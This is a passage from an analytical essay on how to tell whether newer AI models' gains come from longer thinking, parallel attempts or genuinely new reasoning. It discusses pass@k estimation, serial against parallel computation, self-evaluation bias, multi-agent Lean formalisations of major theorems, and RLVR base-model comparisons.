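Ord attributes to longer thinking every point gained with the extra tokens, including points the older model could not have scored with the same number of tokens. A model that repeats itself or never notices its mistakes could write 30 times as much and be no more accurate. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of thought productively.

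*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), by James Tillman of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a model's ability to benefit from longer thinking can depend closely on its training. If a developer trains a model on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, more tokens may improve its answers only up to that length. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had this limitation. Some newer models keep improving well past the compute they used per task in training, which he calls "compute extrapolation". He thinks laboratories began to master it only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains.

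An evaluator can see how much this matters by comparing the models at the newer one's token count instead of the older one's. The same total then divides differently:

$$a_{\text{new}}(t_1)-a_{\text{old}}(t_0)=[a_{\text{new}}(t_1)-a_{\text{old}}(t_1)]+[a_{\text{old}}(t_1)-a_{\text{old}}(t_0)].$$

The first bracket is again a gap at equal tokens, and the second is what the older model gains from thinking for longer. On MATH, the two add up to 34 points. If Claude 3.5 had improved as fast as Claude 3.7 with 30 times the tokens, it would have gained 28 points and the gap would still be 6. If it had improved half as fast, the gap would be 20. If extra tokens had not helped it at all, the gap would be 34, and all of the improvement would be due to training.

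Ord's data include only one token count for the older model, so we can't tell from them whether the 28 points are a quantitative gain. To find out, an evaluator would have to give the older model the larger budget and the best available way of using it, such as prompts to check and revise its answer.

Even if the older model failed that test, the newer one may still be using only familiar steps. A student who learns to check each line and start again after a mistake will solve more problems and take longer over them. The student's reasoning has improved, but a teacher could still follow all of it. Neither version of the calculation takes the reasoning itself into account, so neither can be used to distinguish this student from one who has found a new method.

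### Applying the split to newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same split for 2026 models. Ord thought it even more important to compare successive reasoning models to find out how ten times as much reinforcement learning changes the line. The extra training could move the line up or to the left, make it steeper, or extend it to longer chains of thought. He noted that people inside the labs could easily make this comparison, while outsiders have to use released models, which also differ in pretraining and other respects. Any improvement from those other differences would make the effect of reinforcement learning look larger than it is.

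That problem has become worse. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR found that the logarithmic measure of loss published by OpenAI had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. At Anthropic, loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing those two models would require dividing the gain into three parts: better pretraining, better reinforcement learning at equal tokens, and longer thinking. Ord's percentages for 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the newest models. The AI Security Institute found that, under the same token limits, newer models often solve tasks that older ones rarely did, which suggests that the first two parts have been substantial.

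*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing different sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small open models, on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty. Larger models solved harder problems, with diminishing returns to size, but the number of tokens per correct answer didn't change consistently. The advantage of larger models was therefore greater accuracy, not shorter reasoning. Because the study compares model sizes, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

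### Larger tasks take people longer too

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating every rise in token use as a reliance on longer thinking. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he points out that a model may use more tokens because it is doing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. He proposes measuring a model's compute cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Under his proposal, only a rise in that fraction counts as inference scaling.

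Suppose skilled people charge $100 an hour. An older model can do one-hour tasks, and two newer models can both do ten-hour tasks but differ in cost.

| Model | Longest task | Human cost | Compute cost | Fraction of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $100 | $1 | 1% |
| Newer model A | 10 hours | $1,000 | $10 | 1% |
| Newer model B | 10 hours | $1,000 | $300 | 30% |

Model A's compute is the same fraction of human cost as the older model's, so Greenblatt would attribute none of its gain to inference scaling. A chart of raw tokens would make it look as if A improved by thinking for longer, because it uses ten times as much compute per task. Model B uses 30 times as large a fraction of human cost as before. Developers could repeat A's improvement many times and still have a model cheaper than a person, but another improvement like B's would raise B's cost to nine times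 the human's.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress during 2025 looked like model A. He illustrates this with plots of cost against task length, but he says he made up the data, so the plots are not evidence for his hypothesis. He allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the key advances probably involved using much more compute relative to human cost.

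A comment on Greenblatt's post suggests comparing the doubling time of the cost per task with the doubling time of the task length a model can handle. If both double every six months, the model's cost stays the same fraction of the human cost. If cost doubles every three months while task length still doubles every six, cost rises 16-fold in a year and task length rises fourfold, so the fraction quadruples.

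The correction makes no difference to Ord's three benchmarks. Both Claude models answered the same questions, which would have taken humans the same amount of time, so using 30 times as many tokens meant 30 times as large a fraction of human cost. Greenblatt challenges the generalization from those benchmarks to AI progress overall, much of which has consisted of models taking on longer tasks.

A constant fraction of human cost also doesn't show whether a gain is qualitative, because that depends on what the older model could do with more money. Greenblatt expects returns to fall off once a model is near its limit. For tasks with easily checked answers, he gives the example of a model that needs eight times as much compute to handle tasks twice as long. At that rate, tasks ten times as long take 1,000 times as much compute. The older model in the table would need $1,000 for a ten-hour task,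 which is what a person would charge. It could match model A, so the gain would be quantitative, even though using the older model would save no money.

Eliassi-Rad's experiment supports part of Greenblatt's premise, because the number of tokens the models wrote grew as a power of the problem's size. But it didn't measure how long people would have taken, and its puzzles are very different from a ten-hour software project.

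Falling prices complicate any measure in dollars. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models, while the price of any given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the fall at about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a score that now costs 30 times as much as a short answer would fall to today's price of a short answer in about 16 months. These price falls reflect cheaper hardware, competition and better models, so a model's cost can fall relative to a human's without any change in its reasoning. Evaluators interested in the reasoning can avoid part of this problem by counting tokens instead of dollars per hour of human work.

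### Training compute is a separate question

Kaplan's article also says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which seems to bear directly on Ord's claim. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a rougher guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of AI progress, and training compute and data for the rest.

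All of this is training compute, whereas Ord's calculation concerns test-time compute. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write 10 million tokens, so 50 million runs of that length would use as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer could let a model think 30 times as long without using any more training compute.

Algorithmic progress also differs from better thinking at equal tokens. Ho and Berg classify reasoning training as an algorithmic innovation, one that probably added less than 20% to the compute used in training. If a new training method teaches a model to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, Kaplan can correctly attribute the improvement to algorithms, and Ord can correctly attribute most of it to longer thinking.

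Kaplan's figures do separate pretraining from everything after it. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, although their pretraining losses were almost identical (0.904 and 0.902). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

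In Ord's comparison, the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 132.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5, at the same loss. But Anthropic tested each Claude model at its best internal settings, which may have allowed Claude 3.7 to think for much longer. The 7.6-point rise could combine a gain from training with a gain from longer thinking. Separating the two would require scores at equal token counts.

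## Separating serial thinking from parallel attempts

A faster model can take more dependent steps in a given time, while extra copies help only with steps that don't depend on one another.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model takes a minute per step. One copy finishes in about 17 hours. A thousand copies take just as long, because only one step can be worked on at a time. A model that runs 2.5 times as fast finishes in less than seven hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a speedup of this kind, a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly and costs $80 per million output tokens instead of $40.

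Most work is a mixture of dependent and independent steps. If a fraction *s* of it has to happen in sequence and *n* copies share the rest equally, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}.$$

When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies finish about 5 times as fast as one, and a thousand copies finish 9.9 times as fast. The speed-up stays below 10 however many copies are added. Making each of the thousand copies 2.5 times as fast raises the total speed-up to almost 25, because it shortens the sequential part too.

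### Problems that resist parallel work

It isn't always obvious which problems have to be solved in sequence. Adding up 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 additions in a row. But 512 people could add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) uses complexity theory to define the difference. A problem is *parallel* if it can be solved by a layered network of simple logic gates in which the number of gates is polynomial in the input size *N* and the number of layers is at most a fixed power of log *N*. All the gates in a layer work at once. For an input of a million items, the square of log₂ *N* is about 400, so a network with that many layers would take 400 consecutive steps instead of a million. Every other problem is *inherently serial*. Most complexity theorists believe that some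 problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

One of the paper's examples is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off and produces each new row from the one before. Eight simple rules determine a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so if the belief that some problems are inherently serial is correct, there is no general way to predict a distant row much faster than by working through the rows before it.

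The distinction matters for language models because nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many dependent steps a transformer can take before it outputs a token. A chain of thought removes the limit, since each new token becomes input for the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that more parallel computation will not be enough for many important problems, and recommend that benchmarks put inherently serial problems in a separate category.

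The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows. Many cases that arise in practice may have a parallel shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For still harder problems, which need exponentially many steps, the obstacle is the total amount of computation, whether it is done serially or in parallel. The paper hypothesizes that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, but no theorem establishes how many dependent steps a particular benchmark question needs.

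Even so, the theory suggests that an older model might solve a problem in one run a few times longer, even if it failed in 10,000 short attempts. Evaluators could then mistake a newer model's success on that problem for a qualitative gain.

### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle for which the difference between long and short chains is extreme. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections in a network, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is connected to the start. Exactly one is, so guessing is right half the time.

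The first theorem compares a single chain of thought, whose length grows polynomially with the size of the network, to a majority vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length. The long chain can solve every case, while the vote does hardly better than guessing as networks grow. The proof relies on the standard but unproved assumption that circuits with a constant number of layers cannot solve every problem a computer can solve with very little memory.

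The researchers studied chains between these extremes with a simplified model of reasoning, the Vertex Query Model. The reasoner can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time, and each lookup uses up part of its chain. If the network consists of two separate paths of length *L*, then *L* − 1 lookups are enough to find the answer. With (*L* − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the reasoner is right exactly half the time, and a vote among any number of such reasoners is no more accurate.

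The exponential result comes from a network with *d* stages. At each stage, a short route of *l* steps and a long one of 2*l* steps lead to the next junction, and the reasoner can't tell in advance which is which. It may look up only the start and points that earlier lookups have revealed. For any δ between 0 and 1, a chain of (1 + δ)2*ld* lookups can succeed with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\delta^2 d/2},$$

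while a chain of at most (1 − δ)1.5*ld* lookups succeeds with probability no higher than

$$\tfrac12+e^{-3\delta^2 d/4}.$$

The table shows this for *l* = 3 and δ = 0.1. The last column gives the number of short chains needed for a majority vote to be right two times out of three.

| Stages | Long chain (lookups) | Success rate | Short chain (lookups) | Success rate | Short chains needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
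| 1,000 | 6,600 | at least 99.3% | 4,050 | at most 50.06% | at least 150,000 |
| 2,000 | 13,200 | at least 99.995% | 8,100 | at most 50.00003% | at least 500 billion |

Doubling the size of the puzzle doubles the length of the long chain and multiplies the number of short chains needed by more than three million. Yet each short chain is more than half as long as the long one, and longer than the shortest route through the network.

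Experiments on much smaller networks showed a similar pattern. The researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on networks of up to five stages, with dead ends added. Some models learned from examples of the shortest route, and others from complete searches that included wrong turns. On the largest networks, the search-trained model always found a valid route, while the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.0%. Its success rate matched that of guessing at every turn, which is 1 in 768 for five stages. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one valid route would require about 2,300 attempts, even with a program to check them all.

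A third model learned from direct routes, without the dead ends and backtracking of a full search. On three-stage networks, it found a valid route 21% of the time at first and 92% of the time after four rounds of further training on its own successful answers. Its chains also grew longer. It had learned to follow a simpler strategy for more steps. An evaluator who compared the model before and after the further training only on short chains, or only by repeated sampling, could easily mistake the improvement for a new kind of reasoning.

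Three open models, each with 32 billion parameters, also needed long chains of thought on a two-stage network. They did little better than guessing with fewer than about 1,000 tokens, partly because they began by describing their general approach. Voting across parallel attempts barely helped below that length.

Mirtaheri and colleagues designed the task to favour long chains, and nobody has proved that transformers reason as the Vertex Query Model assumes. They found that once chains were long enough, raising accuracy took less compute with extra attempts than with longer chains. The best mix of chain length and number of attempts therefore has to be measured for each kind of task.

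### Splitting a fixed budget

An evaluator can measure it by fixing the total number of tokens and dividing them in different ways. With 10 million tokens, a model could make one run of 10 million, two of 5 million, five of 2 million or ten of 1 million. The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct, averaged over problems. If *c* of *n* recorded runs solved a problem, the estimate for that problem is

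$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if two of ten runs succeeded, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison for six models on the AI Security Institute's five main benchmarks. To estimate the result of ten short runs, they reused the ten existing runs for each task and checked whether any had reached a correct answer within a tenth of the total budget. The table shows averages across the models at the largest budget tested, along with the share of failures that splitting the budget recovered.

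| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Failures recovered | Total tokens at which ten runs overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 57% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 32% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 18% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 9% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 7% | 9–10 million |

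Splitting the tokens among several short runs helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. On the other three, the model uses tools and has to build on its earlier work. Ten short runs beat one long run on SWE-Bench Pro only when each short run had at least 2.3 million tokens, compared with about 22,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so its gain of 2.8 points is a third of a problem and could easily be noise.

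The gain on HealthBench is probably overstated. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as a success here if it scored above the median of 0.38. The grader's scores differed from those of two stronger models by a standard deviation of about 0.24. These errors can inflate pass@10 because it counts the best of ten attempts. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions equally often, but that would apply only to an average. An answer that deserves 0.25 would pass about 29% of the time, and if the errors are independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only about one wrong answer in 2,000, which is too few to explain a gain of 19 points.

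The comparison also matches token limits more closely than the number of tokens used. Since most unsuccessful runs outside TerminalBench stopped early, one long run left much of its limit unused, while ten runs started the search ten times. To match the number of tokens used, an evaluator could start a new run whenever one stops, until the total limit is reached.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting. Among the 15 pairs formed by the six models, the newer model gained less in 13 pairs on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath, 11 each on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a single long run. But newer models also fail less often, which leaves fewer failures for extra attempts to recover.

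On FrontierMath, three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten runs of a million tokens each than with one long run. A shortage of failures can't explain that. Some solutions must have needed a longer run, because if the models had found every solution within the first million tokens, the ten short runs would have done at least as well. One or two problems could account for the whole difference.

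To classify the gain between two models, the evaluator should compare the newer model with the older one when the older one divides its budget in the best way for the task. That probably means many short runs on Humanity's Last Exam and a few long ones on SWE-Bench Pro. If the older model catches up under either arrangement, the gain is quantitative, provided that there is a way to identify its correct attempts.

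### Picking the right attempt

Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a problem if any of its k attempts is correct. When no test or proof checker can identify the correct attempt, the model usually has to pick one itself, and it may pick a wrong one.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of the benefit of parallel attempts remains when models evaluate their own work. Even strong models could gain a lot from extra attempts. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, taking the best of five attempts instead of one adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

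For their main experiment, the researchers had two small models write 128 answers to each of a set of mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. Each model then rated its own answers in random groups of four, over several rounds, and submitted the one with the highest average rating. This matched or beat earlier methods, often with less compute. But accuracy stopped improving at an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, however much compute went into rating. When a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose among eight attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task, its accuracy also levelled off, about 9 points below pass@8.

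Repeated rating removes only one kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a model rates a particular wrong answer at least as highly as a particular right one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this probability into two parts:

$$p=\underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The variance measures inconsistency, and the bias measures how firmly the model prefers the wrong answer. The majority verdict of many comparisons will nearly always be right if *p* is 30% for a single comparison, but nearly always wrong if *p* is 70%, in which case additional comparisons make the result worse. In the experiments, variance kept falling as the models used more compute, while bias levelled off. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that bias accounts for 91–99% of the ranking error that remains at high compute budgets.

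More candidates can even lower accuracy. In one method, a model repeatedly merges samples of its earlier answers into new ones. On a programming benchmark, increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 used about 16 times as much compute and lowered the final score by 6 points. In 5.8% of the initial answers to one problem, the model tried to use tools that the test did not allow. It copied this mistake from round to round until 40% of its answers contained it. Discarding the lower-rated half of the pool after each round nearly eliminated the mistake.

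Whether a gain is quantitative can therefore depend on the setting. Suppose an older model scores 50% with one attempt, 75% when counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is correct, and 61% when it chooses among those attempts itself. A newer model scores 70% with one attempt. The older model can overtake the newer one by repeated sampling if a program can check the answers, but it stays 9 points behind if nothing can check them.

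A preliminary experiment by Buvanesh and colleagues suggests that using a different model as the judge can reduce the bias. A comparison between model generations can't use the newer model as the judge, because that model's judgment may be part of the gain under study.

### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task and share their results, which makes them a small collective intelligence in Bostrom's sense. In 2026, teams of agents formalised the proofs of two famous theorems, rewriting them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents could follow existing proofs. Lean also solved the selection problem by rejecting any invalid proof.

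According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete formalisation, which dozens of Claude agents produced by following a simplified version of Wiles's proof. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents.

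| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me platform and a researcher's occasional instructions | Shared database, with one lead agent and 999 helpers |
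| Starting material | Published human proof | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch and 47 lemmas proved in the first run |

The second run was about nine times as fast, but the table shows why the extra agents can't account for all of the speedup. The model was newer, and the team started with a list of milestones and some of the finished proofs. The second run also used a third as many tokens in total, so there was less work to divide among the agents.

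The second run does show how well the task divides. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours put in more than three years of agent time, yet no chain of dependent steps can have taken longer than 28.7 hours. The list of statements made this possible, because in Lean an agent can use a stated result before anyone has proved it. One agent can work on the fortieth milestone while another is still working on the thirty-ninth. Dividing the work this way requires knowing the milestones first. Mathematicians had spent centuries finding a route to the theorem, and the agents did not have to repeat that work.

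The agents' organisation mattered as well as their number. Anthropic's early attempts at the first run failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller ones it depends on and shows agents what to try next. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more generally that agents work together efficiently when they can use one another like tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. A team's failure may therefore reflect poor coordination, even if every agent could do its share of the reasoning.

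The other, larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents began with a blueprint based on the original human proof.

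Besides translating the published arguments, the project found errors in them. Most were minor, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. One published argument, for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a flaw that required a different argument. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Since people and agents worked together, these repairs are weak evidence about what the agents could have found alone.

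The gain over human experts looks mostly quantitative in both projects. Mathematicians had begun formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by hand and expected it to take years. The first run's proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The second run's proof is about a seventh as long as the first, which makes it comparable in size to Mathlib. A large enough group of experts could probably have done the same work, but much more slowly.

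It is still unknown whether an earlier model could have done it. An evaluator could find out by giving an older model the same 60 statements, lemmas, tools and total tokens. Repeating the test on both models with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show how much of the speed came from running more agents. The computers would also need enough capacity for all the agents. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Those failures could easily have been mistaken for a limit on how well the agents work together.

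## Testing whether the earlier model could ever have found the solution

Rerunning a project the size of the Fermat proof with an older model would be expensive, but researchers regularly run the same kind of test on smaller problems. They let a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times before and after a stage of training, then compare which problems it solved at least once.

Most of these experiments study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The *base model* is the model before that training. If the base model can solve a problem within a feasible number of attempts, the training only made the solution more likely. If it would need billions of attempts, the gain on that problem is qualitative. Comparing the base model with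 the trained model isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing two commercial releases, because both models have the same pretraining.

The usual measure is again pass@k. Its estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts, chosen from the *n* recorded ones, that include a correct attempt. Suppose one of five attempts is correct. Four of the ten possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%.

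The counting method, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. The same paper shows that putting the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)², which gives 36% for the measured rate of 20%, produces estimates that are too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the counting method is unbiased. It also proves that no unbiased estimate exists when *n* is smaller than *k*, so an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate of pass@1,000 has to make at least 1,000 attempts.

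### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each model made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, depending on the benchmark.

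The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the largest base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained counterpart solved.

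The loss grew as training went on. The table follows one 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it had not practised on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach, so it stops producing rarer ones that would have worked. Less varied answers explain only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's, its results at large *k* improved slightly but were still worse than the base model's.

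The pattern has exceptions, some in the same paper. Yue and colleagues also trained one model with six different RLVR algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at *k* = 256 (96.4–97.4%, against 96.2%). The largest lead was about six problems, but these results still make it safer to conclude that RLVR added little to the range of problems a model could solve, and sometimes narrowed it, than that RLVR always narrows it.

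Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. This result is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also tried to find out whether the trained model's solutions were ones that the base model might have written. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Suppose a model reads an answer of *T* tokens and gives them the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, each based on the problem and the tokens so far. The perplexity is then

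$$(p_1p_2\cdots p_T)^{-1/T}.$$

The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, about the same as the base model's own most likely answers. But the test covered only two AIME problems, and perplexity is averaged over tokens, so it can stay low even when a crucial step is very unlikely. If the base model would generate a crucial token only once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by about 1.4%.

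### Right answers by luck

A model that attempts a mathematics problem a thousand times may reach the right answer without valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after removing problems the model could guess without reasoning, they found a valid chain for five of six, excluding a seventh they could not judge.

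One solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. After several false starts, the base model sets up the right equation and gets the right answer, 73. But it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so the method is sound but the model was lucky to get the answer. Yue and colleagues had picked this solution by hand from 2,048 attempts.

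Guessing matters more when few answers are possible. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but picking from the 30 answers at random would give a 95% chance of finding the right one within 89 attempts.

As a remedy they propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at a threshold of 20%, and a model trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, solved 22.7%. At a threshold of 80%, the base model fell to 1.1% and the trained one to 12.0%. Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

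$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

At *k* = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. Pass@k with many attempts therefore measures almost entirely whether a model ever succeeds rather than how reliably it does.

That is a serious defect for someone buying a model, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the older model could have found a solution should count rare successes, provided that they are not guesses. A threshold of 20% would exclude every problem on which the model needs more than about 14 attempts for a 95% chance of success. It makes more sense to base the threshold on how many attempts are feasible. For 1,000 attempts, τ should be about 0.3%. When random guessing succeeds more often than that, the evaluator needs problems that nobody can guess, such as programs that have to pass many tests. On a run of about 50 programming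 problems, Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern: the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed.

The test is meaningful only if "could ever have found" means "could have found within a stated number of attempts". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any language model gives every correct solution some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Random text would too, although with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token solution would turn up only about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts.

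### What a run of failures proves

A model that fails *n* times in a row may have a success rate of zero, or it may have been unlucky. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for large *n* but somewhat too high for small *n*. The table gives exact values for numbers of attempts common in this research.

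| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |

At the highest plausible success rate after *n* failures, another *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So after 256 failures, the next 256 attempts could still be very likely to solve the problem. To establish that *k* attempts have less than a 5% chance of solving it, an evaluator needs about 58 times *k* failures. For 1,000 attempts, that is 58,000 failures on a single problem, which would cost $2,900 at five cents an attempt.

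Chance also makes problems look newly solvable or newly lost. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the same model takes the test twice, the two results for that problem will differ about half the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents 64 attempts per problem before and after training them to use a search tool. Both versions solved 84 of the mathematics problems, with three solved only by the trained agent and three only by the base agent. Chance alone could explain those differences. On one group of search questions, the trained agent gained five problems and lost one, but these changes are also too few to settle much.

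### Problems the base model never solved

Luck can't explain some of the other results. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote new puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They also invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours and reject all others. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After training on other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100.

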